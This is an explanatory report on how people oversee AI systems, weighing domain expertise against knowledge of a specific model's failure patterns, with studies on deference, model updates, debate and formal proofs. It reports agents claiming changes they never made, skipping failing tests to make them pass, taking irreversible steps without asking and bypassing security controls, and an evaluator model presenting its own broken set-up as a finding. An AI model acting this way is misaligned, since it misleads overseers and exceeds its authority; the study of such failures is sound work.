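Fortune (2026) reports that with the tool, the groups' outlines were about equally good. AI narrowed the gap less when people wrote the article itself, and it helped the marketing specialists more than the people from distant jobs. Iavor Bojinov, one of the researchers, told Charter, a publication about work, that people using AI in an area they don't understand are "just performing at the baseline of the model". He thought they might catch something blatantly wrong but could not otherwise improve the output. His explanation is plausible, but the experiment compared how well people did the work, which is only indirect evidence about catching errors. The group of insiders was also small, with twelve people.

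*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, with more mixed results, in which 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble developed product ideas with or without AI. Without AI, research staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but both groups produced balanced proposals when they used it. This suggests that AI can fill gaps in domain competence, at least when people are proposing ideas. But AI helped mainly by improving the ideas people generated, and did much less to improve their choice among those ideas. The researchers conclude that human judgement is still valuable in making that choice, but this doesn't show that specialists judge better than outsiders.

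Among qualified people, experience may be a poor predictor of who benefits from AI. *Heterogeneity and Predictors of the Effects of AI Assistance on Radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) studied 140 radiologists who used AI on 15 chest X-ray tasks. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict how much AI helped, and weaker radiologists did not consistently gain more than stronger ones. Whether the AI was right mattered a great deal, because its errors made the radiologists less accurate. Like the studies of pilots, this one included only people in the profession, so it cannot show how much radiological training protects someone from a wrong AI prediction.

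### Good results and caught errors

An overseer's job is to notice when the AI is wrong, and overall accuracy can be a misleading measure of how well they do it. Suppose an AI system makes 100 decisions and gets 90 right. One overseer approves everything, catching no errors and leaving 90 decisions correct. Another corrects five of the ten errors but also overrules six correct decisions, leaving 89 correct. The first overseer has the higher score, but the second is far more useful if the AI's errors do much more harm than the needless changes.

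Tournament results and the quality of an article or a product idea can't separate these two kinds of overseer. Riedl and Weidmann come closer to separating them with a second dataset, in which 1,621 people classified reviews as positive or negative or answered questions from a law school admission test. Most saw an AI system's answer, its confidence and an explanation, but could not ask it anything. The others worked alone.

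| Task | AI accuracy | Effect of AI on people's accuracy when it was right | Effect when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 84% | +6.3 points | −10.9 points |
| Beer reviews | 84% | +11.3 points | −13.2 points |
| Law school admission test | 65% | +24.7 points | −14.2 points |

On every task, people with AI were more accurate overall than either people or the AI alone. But on all 23 questions that the AI got wrong, they did worse than people who had no AI. People also differed widely in how much they deferred to the AI, and on two of the three tasks, deference varied almost as much as the quality of their own judgement. Someone who defers a lot will appear to work well with an accurate system but badly with one that makes more mistakes.

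The chatbot data look more encouraging. People did better with the chatbot than alone even on questions it usually got wrong by itself, which Riedl and Weidmann take as a sign that users were checking its answers and drawing out useful reasoning. But they measured the chatbot's accuracy on each question in separate tests. In the conversations with users, it may have given a correct answer, or a wrong one with helpful working, so the result doesn't directly measure error detection either.

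More informative data come from 343 people who wrote down their own answer before they consulted the chatbot. In 1,395 cases, either the person's first answer was right and the chatbot usually got that question wrong, or the person's first answer was wrong and the chatbot usually got it right. Someone who followed the chatbot 70% of the time, regardless of who was right, would adopt 70% of its correct answers and keep 30% of their own correct answers, which adds up to 100%. The actual rates added up to 147%, so people could to some extent tell which answer to trust. They may have known the subject or the chatbot's weaknesses, or noticed that its explanation made no sense.

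Solo ability seems to have offered little protection. Riedl and Weidmann used their fitted model to estimate how often people who would have been right alone ended up wrong with AI. The rate was about 15% with GPT-4o and about 21% with Llama, and it differed little between the bottom, middle and top thirds for solo ability. These figures come from simulations, not from observing people change their answers. More than half of the harm with GPT-4o came on questions it could usually answer, so much of it was probably due to confusion or carelessness rather than a failure to catch errors. To learn whether understanding the system helps people catch its errors, researchers would have to vary that understanding deliberately, as some experiments try to do by teaching people where a model fails.

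## Can an overseer learn to predict a modern AI system?

Overseers can learn which kinds of task an AI system tends to get wrong, but they can't predict its next action as reliably as a well-trained pilot can predict an autopilot's. This knowledge can also go out of date when the developer changes the model. Much of the evidence comes from older chatbots and simple classifiers, which current systems have far surpassed, so it is better evidence of people's expectations than of what AI can do now.

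### What an autopilot has and an AI agent lacks

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or an email account to act for the user. Four properties make a flight management system predictable, at least in principle, and an agent has them only partly, if at all.

| | Flight management system | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finite, documented modes | Yes, and a display labels the active ones | Only in the settings around the model, such as permissions |
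| Same response to the same input | Yes, if the mode and the flight conditions are the same | Often not |
| A rule to look up | Yes, although pilots' manuals can leave it out | No |
| Stability between updates | The rules seldom change | The developer may replace the model several times a year |

Pilots don't always benefit from these advantages. The Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS existed. In another case, no display showed the altitude at which the autopilot of a climbing plane had begun to level off. But in both cases an engineer could find the rule, write it down and put the missing information on a screen. Nobody can do this for a language model, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, not from rules that somebody wrote.

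Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. This randomness also rules out the formal test that Degani and colleagues applied to the autopilot. Small changes in wording can also affect whether the answer is right. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, give the example of a model that fails at "Add 3913 and 92" but gets the sum right when the user types "3913 + 92 =". Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, list this probabilistic and opaque behaviour among the new difficulties for overseers, along with greater autonomy and performance that drifts over time.

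Agents do share some features with cockpit automation. A user can often choose whether a coding agent asks before each change. These permission settings are modes in the strict sense, and someone who forgets which one is on can make an ordinary mode error. Tool access has a similar effect. If a user says "Tidy up my inbox", an agent without access to their email will give advice, while one with access may delete messages.

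An agent's context, meaning everything it has read so far in the session, is harder to track. It changes as the agent opens files and web pages, and it can alter what the agent does next without a command from the user. This resembles an indirect mode change, except that the user sees no label showing that it has happened.

Users can also believe a system has a mode that it lacks. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases a complaint from someone who wanted an agent only to give advice and found it rewriting the text. An autopilot would have separate modes for advising and editing, but here the restriction existed only in the user's instructions, or perhaps the user never stated it.

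### Judging a model by one answer

People have no manual for an AI system, so they tend to judge it by a few of its answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how they do this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Online participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 sets of test tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles.

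For most pairs of questions picked at random, the answer to one did not change people's estimate for the other. When it did, the changes followed patterns that Vafa and colleagues could partly predict with BERT, a small language model they trained on the judgements. BERT's predictions suggest that people change their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

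Many of these inferences would be sensible about a person. Someone who can work out an economic quantity can probably do basic arithmetic. But Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model, worked out an economic quantity correctly and got a basic arithmetic question wrong. It also worked out where one football player ended up after a series of swaps, but failed on an almost identical problem about another player.

Vafa and colleagues then combined BERT's estimates of people's beliefs with the real answers of eight models. For each question, the score was

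*b* if the model was right, or *α*(1 − *b*) if it was wrong

where *b* is the estimated belief, from 0 to 1, that the model would be right, and *α* is the cost of using a wrong answer relative to the benefit of using a right one. If the two matter equally (*α* = 1), a person should use the model whenever they think it more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer is 99 times as important, they should wait until they are 99% sure. The researchers scaled the totals so that perfect foresight would score 1.

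| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight models at the lowest threshold, but the lowest score at the highest threshold, 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, people can do worse with a more capable model because they become overconfident in it. The evidence for this is thin because all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 at the 99% threshold. The researchers also calculated the scores from 500 sampled pairs of questions and a model of people's beliefs, without watching anyone decide whether to use an AI system.

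At that threshold, nearly all of the score comes from the questions a model got wrong. Judging by the scores, people would have given every model, weak or strong, a little over a 60% chance of getting those questions right. The safer conclusion is that people were poor at predicting the errors of all eight models.

The participants had seen only one answer from a model they could not identify, so the study shows what people assume about a system they don't yet understand, not what they could learn with practice. Experts can make the same assumptions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns researchers not to assume that a model with one skill also has the related skills a person would have. A model may define "metaphor" correctly and still fail to recognise metaphors in a text, which would be easy for anyone who understood the definition.

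### Easy questions were not safe

If an AI system got the easy questions right, an overseer could concentrate on the hard ones. Zhou and colleagues tested whether this was true of 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting a schedule. The researchers rated each question's difficulty by how often people expected the average person to get it wrong, and put it to the models in 15 wordings.

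The models got harder questions wrong more often, so people's sense of difficulty helped somewhat in predicting errors. But apart from GPT-4 on the science questions, there was almost no range of easy questions on which the models could be trusted. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. The newer models also declined to answer much less often, and gave plausible wrong answers instead.

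In a second study, participants saw the models' answers and judged whether they were correct. They often accepted wrong answers, even to questions that people recognise as hard. The models' errors and the participants' checking mistakes were both rare enough to be safe only for easy sums and a wide range of anagrams. Checking these tasks takes little knowledge, since anyone can see whether the letters of an anagram match. Most participants were not experts, so specialists might have caught more of the errors in the science answers.

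Zhou and colleagues left out models that use tools or reason at length, as current ones do, so their error rates are out of date. Later work has looked at another obstacle to prediction: a model may not behave the same way twice. *Beyond accuracy*, a 2026 study, ran twelve models three times each on an educational assessment task. Several were flawless whenever they finished it but failed outright on at least one run. An overseer who had tried such a model only once would have seen either a perfect result or a complete failure, and learned little about what to expect next. *PredictaBoard* (2025) benchmarks how predictable a model's scores are.

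### 79% on one kind of task, 25% on another

An overseer may be able to predict how often a system succeeds at a given kind of task, even if single answers are hard to predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents succeeded an estimated 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs trained models for users.

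Task length made less difference. In October 2026, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Someone who predicted the agents' success only from task length would therefore miss much of the variation.

These rates are also rising quickly. In March, the agents had completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the longer ones. A researcher who learned in spring how much to trust the agents would have badly underestimated them by autumn.

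The figures don't show how many of the failures were hard to spot. An agent that stops and asks for help fails to complete the task alone, but it doesn't mislead anyone.

### Tasks finished in the wrong way

An agent can also surprise users by doing the job in a way they didn't expect, which success rates don't measure. Mittal and colleagues call these surprises "agentic delegation failures". They looked for complaints about how the agent did the work and excluded cases where it wasn't capable enough.

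The researchers used a language model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. It found 6,623 descriptions of such failures, which they sorted into 23 categories and seven groups:

| Group | Share of reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and resources | 29.0% | The agent runs on long after it has stopped making progress |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | The user approves a plan and the agent does something else |
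| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | The agent reports a change that it never made |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | The agent takes a step that is hard to undo without asking |
| Social norms | 6.8% | The agent gives in to the user against the evidence |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | The agent reveals customers' names and bookings |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Asked to make failing tests pass, the agent marks them to be skipped |

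Some of these have close parallels in aviation, and Mittal and colleagues list "mode error" among the older research terms that fit. But traditional automation works within a fixed set of actions, whereas an agent has to interpret a vague request and decide how to carry it out. Knowing how to do the task may not be enough to catch the resulting errors. In one complaint, an agent reported updating 15 files, but in one of them it had added a function that nothing used. A good programmer could see this by opening the file, but would first need a reason to doubt the report.

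The shares in the table show what Reddit users post about, which is a poor guide to how often each failure happens. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, and the failures these users had met most often were not the ones reported most on Reddit. When asked to recall a failure, only 36 of the 73 described a specific one that fitted the definition. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, but 13 of the 16 people who later read a description of it said they had experienced it. Like the pilots with inert knowledge, they needed a prompt to recall what they knew.

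Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Across the 23 categories, they tended to rate more serious failures, such as agents bypassing security controls, as harder to notice (*ρ* = −0.61). These ratings reflect only what participants expected, since nobody tested whether they would have caught any failures.

People who had experienced a failure rated it about half a point easier to notice, on a five-point scale, than people who thought it plausible but had never experienced it. Experience may have taught them what to look for. But people who encounter a failure without noticing it will say they have never experienced it, and this alone could produce the difference.

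Some users did describe learning from a failure. One, whose agent had gone beyond the task, now reads the changed lines before accepting any work, because the agent's summary may be wrong. This user has gained a modest understanding of that particular system, having learned not to rely on its summaries, but still can't predict when one will be wrong.

### Lessons in where a model fails

People can learn a system's weak spots if these follow a simple pattern. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this with a game in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. Players decided whether box-like objects were defective, with advice from an AI system called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Accepting its advice earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Players could instead press "compute", which always gave the correct answer but earned nothing.

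The computer decided at random which objects were defective, so no player could become good at the task itself. But Marvin's errors followed a pattern. For example, it might be wrong about every blue square. Accepting everything and computing everything both earned nothing on average, so players could only make money by learning when Marvin was wrong.

This makes the game a cleaner test than the studies of pilots, because Marvin's players had no domain competence and still gained from knowing the system. But they also had a button that solved the problem perfectly, which few real overseers have. Bansal and colleagues also found that players learned the pattern of Marvin's errors more easily when it involved fewer features and when the errors were not random. A language model's errors are unlikely to meet either condition.

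Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave people short written descriptions of how well an AI system did on particular kinds of cases. Their 225 participants looked for fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. The descriptions could make people more accurate by helping them spot the AI's failures and by getting them to rely on it more where it was strong.

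Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, instead used a lesson to teach people when to trust the AI. An algorithm found groups of cases where people trusted it too much or too little, and a language model described each group in words. Participants then practised on examples and received feedback. The lesson improved accuracy by about 5% when the task was to find traffic lights in street images, but had no clear benefit when people answered exam-style questions with ChatGPT's help.

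One possible reason for the null result is that ChatGPT explained its answers, which already gave people something to judge them by. Another is that its errors did not fall into groups that people could learn to recognise. The exam questions a chatbot gets wrong may have nothing visible in common, unlike the scenes an image detector gets wrong, which may look alike. Two tasks are too few to tell whether either explanation is right, and both experiments measured people's overall accuracy with the AI's help, not how many of its errors they caught.

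### When the model changes

In Bansal and colleagues' game, players made 150 decisions, and an update after the first 75 raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players, the update only removed errors. If Marvin had been wrong about all blue squares, it might now be wrong only about small ones. Those players did better than they would have without the update. For other players, the update raised accuracy by the same amount but introduced new errors. They did worse than they would have without it, because they had to learn a new pattern of errors.

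A worst case shows how this can happen. Suppose a player has learned exactly when Marvin is wrong. Out of 100 objects, they accept the 80 correct recommendations, compute the other 20 themselves and earn $3.20. Marvin's accuracy then rises from 80% to 85%, but all 15 of its errors now fall among the 80 objects where the player trusts it. If the player carries on as before, they accept 65 correct recommendations and 15 wrong ones, and earn $0.20. Someone who knew nothing about Marvin and accepted everything would earn $1.00.

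Bansal and colleagues measure how far an update preserves what users have learned with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

A compatibility score of 1 means that an update introduces no new errors. To see what ordinary training produces, the researchers trained classifiers on 200 records to predict whether convicts would reoffend, borrowers would default or hospital patients would die, then replaced them with versions trained on 5,000. Every replacement was better overall, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Up to a point, adding a penalty for new errors during training raised compatibility with little loss of accuracy.

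Language models have the same problem. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared three versions of GPT-4o, released between May and November 2024, and three of Llama 3. In 22.9% of the cases it examined, the model became worse at meeting a requirement after an update. Large declines were almost twice as common for requirements the prompt didn't state. When the prompt didn't ask for text that was easy to skim, the August version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce it. Users are especially vulnerable to these changes because they have come to expect behavior they never had to request.

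It is also hard to tell which cases an update has broken. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested easily measured warning signs, such as low confidence or a large difference between the old and new versions' behaviour, and found that none worked universally. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for users' difficulty seeing what has changed. It notes that performance tends to recover as people relearn the system, but they make avoidable errors in the meantime. Some may also defer to the new version just because it is newer.

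A model's behaviour can also drift within a single conversation. According to *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), people judge this drift better when they can see some of the activity inside the model. Such a view would be closer to a cockpit's mode display than an ordinary chat window is.

### More valuable, or out of reach?

Understanding the specific system may matter more for AI than for autopilots, because people's ordinary expectations of AI serve them so badly. That depends on the system's failures being uneven rather than random. If they are random, there is no stable rule to learn, so there is no point in teaching people to predict them.

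Suppose an overseer has 100 tasks from each of OpenAI's two extremes, monitoring and coding, but time to check only 100 in total. At the reported rates, the agents would fail at 21 of the monitoring tasks and 75 of the coding tasks. An overseer who checked tasks at random would find about 48 of the 96 failures, while one who knew the pattern would check all the coding tasks and find 75. If the agents had failed equally often at both kinds of task, studying them would not have helped the overseer find more failures.

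So understanding the system is more valuable when its performance is uneven, as long as the unevenness is regular enough to learn. But that understanding doesn't help the overseer identify which of the 100 coding tasks went wrong. To find those, they have to inspect the work or run a test on it.

The second reading is strongest for detailed knowledge. A pilot can learn what happens at 64 knots and use it for years, but a list of questions one version of a model gets wrong may be useless within months. Broader knowledge probably lasts longer. Expecting an agent's reports to be unreliable, or checking what it has permission to do, will still be somewhat useful after an update. The same may be true of general skill at working out what a chatbot needs to know, although nobody has shown that this skill helps people catch errors.

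Overseers may not be able to acquire even the broader knowledge just by using the system. They can remember only the failures they noticed, and participants in Mittal and colleagues' study expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. OpenAI could quantify its agents' weak spots because it measured results across many tasks. A single overseer who has seen a few dozen tasks, and checked only some of them, would struggle to tell a 25% success rate from a run of bad luck.

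## What can an overseer do who cannot perform the AI's task?

An overseer who cannot perform an AI system's task can still choose what work to give it, test and question what it produces, and reject the result. But they can't take over when it fails, and often can't tell which of its outputs are wrong. How much this matters depends on whether they can recognise good work. Someone who can't write software can still see that a booking page doesn't take bookings, but a hospital manager can't check an AI system's report on a brain scan in this way.

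### Two parts of one judgement

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence comes in, shows how system-specific understanding and domain competence fit together:

odds that an output is wrong = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds that an output is wrong reflect how often this system fails at this kind of task. If it fails 10% of the time, it produces 10 wrong outputs for every 90 right ones, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. An overseer gets this number from understanding the specific system.

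The likelihood ratio of a warning sign is how many times more likely the sign is to appear in a wrong output than in a right one. An overseer needs domain competence to spot the sign and know how strongly it indicates an error. An accountant, for example, may notice that the profit in an AI-written report is implausibly high for the company's sales.

Suppose an AI system does seven kinds of task equally often. It fails 2% of the time at five of them and 30% of the time at the other two, so its average failure rate is 10%. One warning sign is ten times as likely to appear in a wrong output as in a right one, but only a domain expert can see it. The table shows the probability of error that each of three overseers would assign to an output with this sign.

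| What the overseer knows | Task the system fails 2% of the time | Task the system fails 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| The work, and the system's average failure rate | 53% | 53% |
| The work, and the failure rate for each kind of task | 17% | 81% |
| Only the failure rate for each kind of task | 2% | 30% |

The overseer in the top row starts from odds of 1 to 9 whatever the task, multiplies them by ten, and gets 10 to 9, or 53%. The overseer in the middle row starts from 2 to 98 or 30 to 70, depending on the task, and so reaches two very different answers. The overseer in the bottom row can't see the sign, so their estimate never changes.

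As with OpenAI's coding agents, an overseer with only system knowledge knows where to check, but not which output is wrong. Even so, the overseer in the bottom row would cut the failure rate of the work they accept from 10% to 2%, without reading any output, by refusing to use the system for the two unreliable kinds of task. But they would lose the system's help with two-sevenths of the work, most of which it would have done correctly.

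An overseer with domain competence alone can check the wrong output. Suppose a sign of error appears in 50% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones. An output without the sign has an 18% chance of being wrong if it comes from a kind of task the AI does unreliably, slightly more than the 17% chance for an output with the sign from a kind it does reliably. An expert who knew only the AI's average error rate would check the second output and pass the first.

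In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues saw experts struggle without knowledge of the AI system. People with a background in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check how the AI had graded 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many still tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about using what they understood of the AI's strengths and weaknesses to find points it had wrongly awarded. These findings are based on the participants' impressions rather than a count of the errors they caught.

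The two factors are also less separate than the formula suggests, because the value of a sign depends on who or what produced the work. *The Verification Problem* points out that a polished document used to be some evidence of careful work, because polish took effort. An AI system can produce equally polished work whether or not the content is right, which brings the likelihood ratio close to one. An expert who has spent decades judging colleagues' work has to stop relying on that sign.

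### Proofs and tests

A computer can sometimes check work that the overseer cannot. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The written version is 1,147 pages long. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that OpenAI still hadn't released it in mid-November, when physicists it had appointed affirmed a version in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

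Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the definitions and earlier results. An accepted proof shows that the theorem is true as stated, so nobody has to trust OpenAI's model or read the whole argument. According to *Automation and Validation* (2025), a wrong proof could pass only if it happened to exploit an unknown bug in the checker. People are far more likely to have asked for a proof of the wrong statement.

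The proof checker Lean would accept a proof that every prime number divisible by four is greater than a million. The statement is true, because there are no such primes, but it is worthless. A definition of Yang–Mills theory could have a similar flaw, perhaps by allowing a theory in which particles never affect one another, and only someone who knows the physics would notice. An overseer who uses a proof checker therefore still needs domain competence, but only to check the definitions and the statement of the theorem, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

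People also have to judge how much the result achieves and who deserves credit for it, because a proof checker can do neither. The result settles half of a Millennium Prize problem, but the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), reporting for the committee of physicists, said that the earlier human work behind the proof had not received enough credit.

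Most work has no formal statement for a computer to check. Software comes fairly close, because programmers can write tests that run the code and compare the result with what it should be. But tests catch only the failures that somebody thought to test for. In *The Verification Problem*, a developer describes having two coding agents rebuild part of a product with full test coverage. Every test passed, but the developer then went through the product by hand and found that a new customer without a subscription couldn't sign up.

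Finding that fault required knowing what the product was for and using it as a customer would, but no programming skill. Overseers who can't code can test products this way, though it reveals only faults that show up in use. For example, someone could use a website for months without discovering that it exposes customers' passwords.

### Asking another AI, or the same one

An overseer could also ask a second AI system to look for mistakes. MIT Sloan reports that Catalini and his fellow researchers call this a "tempting shortcut". *When we cannot keep up with verification*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, explains that two systems that share the same assumptions reinforce the same errors, leaving people with a false sense of certainty.

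Suppose, for illustration, that an output has a 30% chance of being wrong and the second system approves 95% of right outputs. By the odds formula, its approval lowers the risk to 8% if it approves only 20% of wrong outputs, but only to 27% if it shares the first system's blind spots and approves 80% of them. The overseer sees the same verdict either way, so to find out which kind of reviewer they have, they would need to test it on outputs whose errors an expert had already found.

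The other obvious approach is to question the original system. *Supervising AI* (Neely, 2026) retells the story of a consultant who spent five hours with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turning her method of mapping workflows into an agent. Claude Code wrote code that she couldn't fully understand. When it reported an error that nobody had noticed, she was pleased at first, then wondered how many other errors there were.

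She couldn't audit the code, so she had Claude build a visual display of what it had made, and she keeps asking questions about it, such as why one workflow ranks above another and where an assumption came from. Neely compares this to questioning an expert witness about the conclusion instead of the method, and warns that it is slow and gives no certainty.

The consultant knew about workflows, so she could recognise an odd ranking even though she couldn't read the code that produced it. Neely says little about this advantage. An overseer with no knowledge of the subject would have nothing to compare the AI's answers with, and those answers may themselves be wrong.

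Researchers study how a weaker judge can supervise a stronger AI system. In "consultancy", one model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. In "debate", two models argue for opposing answers and the judge picks a winner. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that people using AI are usually in the position of the consultancy judge, reviewing one model's answer. In earlier experiments, judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate, and human judges often went wrong because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

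But the researchers in those experiments assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) objects that this can make consultancy look artificially weak, because the consultant may have to defend an answer it would not otherwise give. The objection is fair if the question is how useful consultancy ordinarily is, but it matters less for oversight, because an overseer is there for the times when the system argues confidently for something false.

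### How well do non-experts judge?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested both arrangements on people who knew little about the subject. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten developments in science and technology, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

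| Arrangement | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, several judges with a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Only the increases in the first and last rows were statistically reliable. People who felt very sure after the debate were more likely to be right, which would help an overseer decide when to seek advice.

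The results are less impressive than the increases suggest. Random guessing between two statements would be right half the time. Single judges started below 50%, so part of their gain only brought them up to chance, and they finished less than eight points above it. An overseer who approved AI decisions with 58% accuracy would let many mistakes through.

The evidence that debate works better than consultancy is also weaker than it looks. Carro and colleagues found that debate produced a reliable improvement and consultancy did not, but that doesn't show that the two reliably differ. The five human experiments had 507 participants in total, or roughly 100 each, and with two groups of that size, the gap of about nine points between the final scores could easily be chance.

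AI judges did much better than people on these questions, with or without a debate. GPT-5.2 was right 84.9% of the time before reading a debate and 90.4% after. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could plausibly be due to chance. The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because the researchers made sure many of the human judges started with false beliefs. Even so, a non-expert would have done better to ask GPT-5.2 than to judge the debate. That works only when another available model can already answer correctly and the overseer knows that it can.

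Debate seems to help most when the judge lacks information. In several earlier experiments, the models could read a passage that the judge couldn't see, and their arguments brought out the evidence the judge needed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that the advantage over consultancy was smaller in other work, which included mathematics and coding. In coding tasks, the judge can already see the problem and the proposed answer. Such a judge needs the ability to follow the argument more than another fact, and a few hundred words of debate may not provide that ability.

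*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) studies a more ordinary situation, in which people see an AI system's suggestions before answering. It separately examined 122 items on which the AI had low confidence, where human judgement ought to be most useful. With one form of assistance, people's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right, but when it was wrong the change was 5.3 points and not statistically reliable. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

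We can use those two rates to calculate how strongly a person's rejection of a suggestion indicates that it is wrong. People rejected 39% of wrong suggestions and 23% of right ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.7. If an output has a 30% chance of being wrong, a rejection raises that chance to 42%. The hypothetical expert's warning sign, with a likelihood ratio of ten, raised it to 81%.

### When experts grade by hand

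Overseers who can't grade a system's work themselves may rely on published scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it, so the index gave overseers little basis for choosing between the two.

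Epoch also gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models met that standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. The models tended to stop after their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better human work, which is a reason not to let them do the grading.

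An error from an October round of the same project shows what an expert adds. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models. Astra set their token budget, the limit on how much text they could produce, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who had run such experiments would suspect the set-up, but to a reader who hadn't, the failures would look like a precise result.

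Splitting a benchmark index by subject shows some differences between models that a single score hides. Lee does this with Epoch's index in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, but lower in software engineering, by 164 to 167. An overseer who can't program could use the software engineering scores to choose a model for a programming task. However, benchmarks tend to include tasks that are easy to grade, and Hong and colleagues found that models do worse at open-ended work, where grading takes judgement.

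Hand grading can also justify less checking. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

All this comes from one organisation, and some of its standards are house style, such as how a chart should look. The 17-point gap might be smaller or larger elsewhere. The grading also complicates the formula, which uses failure rates as a prior. Overseers can learn those rates without being able to do the task, but only after somebody with domain competence has graded enough outputs.

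### Dividing the work

Since few people have both kinds of knowledge, an organisation could split the job. Faas and colleagues distinguish domain experts from "oversight experts", who have trained to detect AI failures. Gaube and colleagues, 20 researchers from fields including computer science, psychology and law, propose a similar division and arrange it in layers. Markus Langer and Anna Maria Feit co-wrote both papers, so support for the idea is a little narrower than it might seem.

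In one of Gaube and colleagues' examples, an AI system looks for bleeding on brain scans. A radiologist corrects its reports on individual patients, a clinical safety officer monitors its performance across many patients for drift, and a committee can limit its use to certain groups of patients. The safety officer can notice that radiologists have started overruling the system twice as often as last month without knowing how to read a scan.

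In the odds formula, the safety officer knows the prior and the radiologist knows the likelihood ratio. With the invented numbers, the officer alone would put the risk for a suspicious output at 30%, and the radiologist alone would put it at 53%. They would reach 81% only by combining what they know. This division of work therefore depends on the officer telling radiologists, before they read the next scan, which kinds of scan the system gets wrong.

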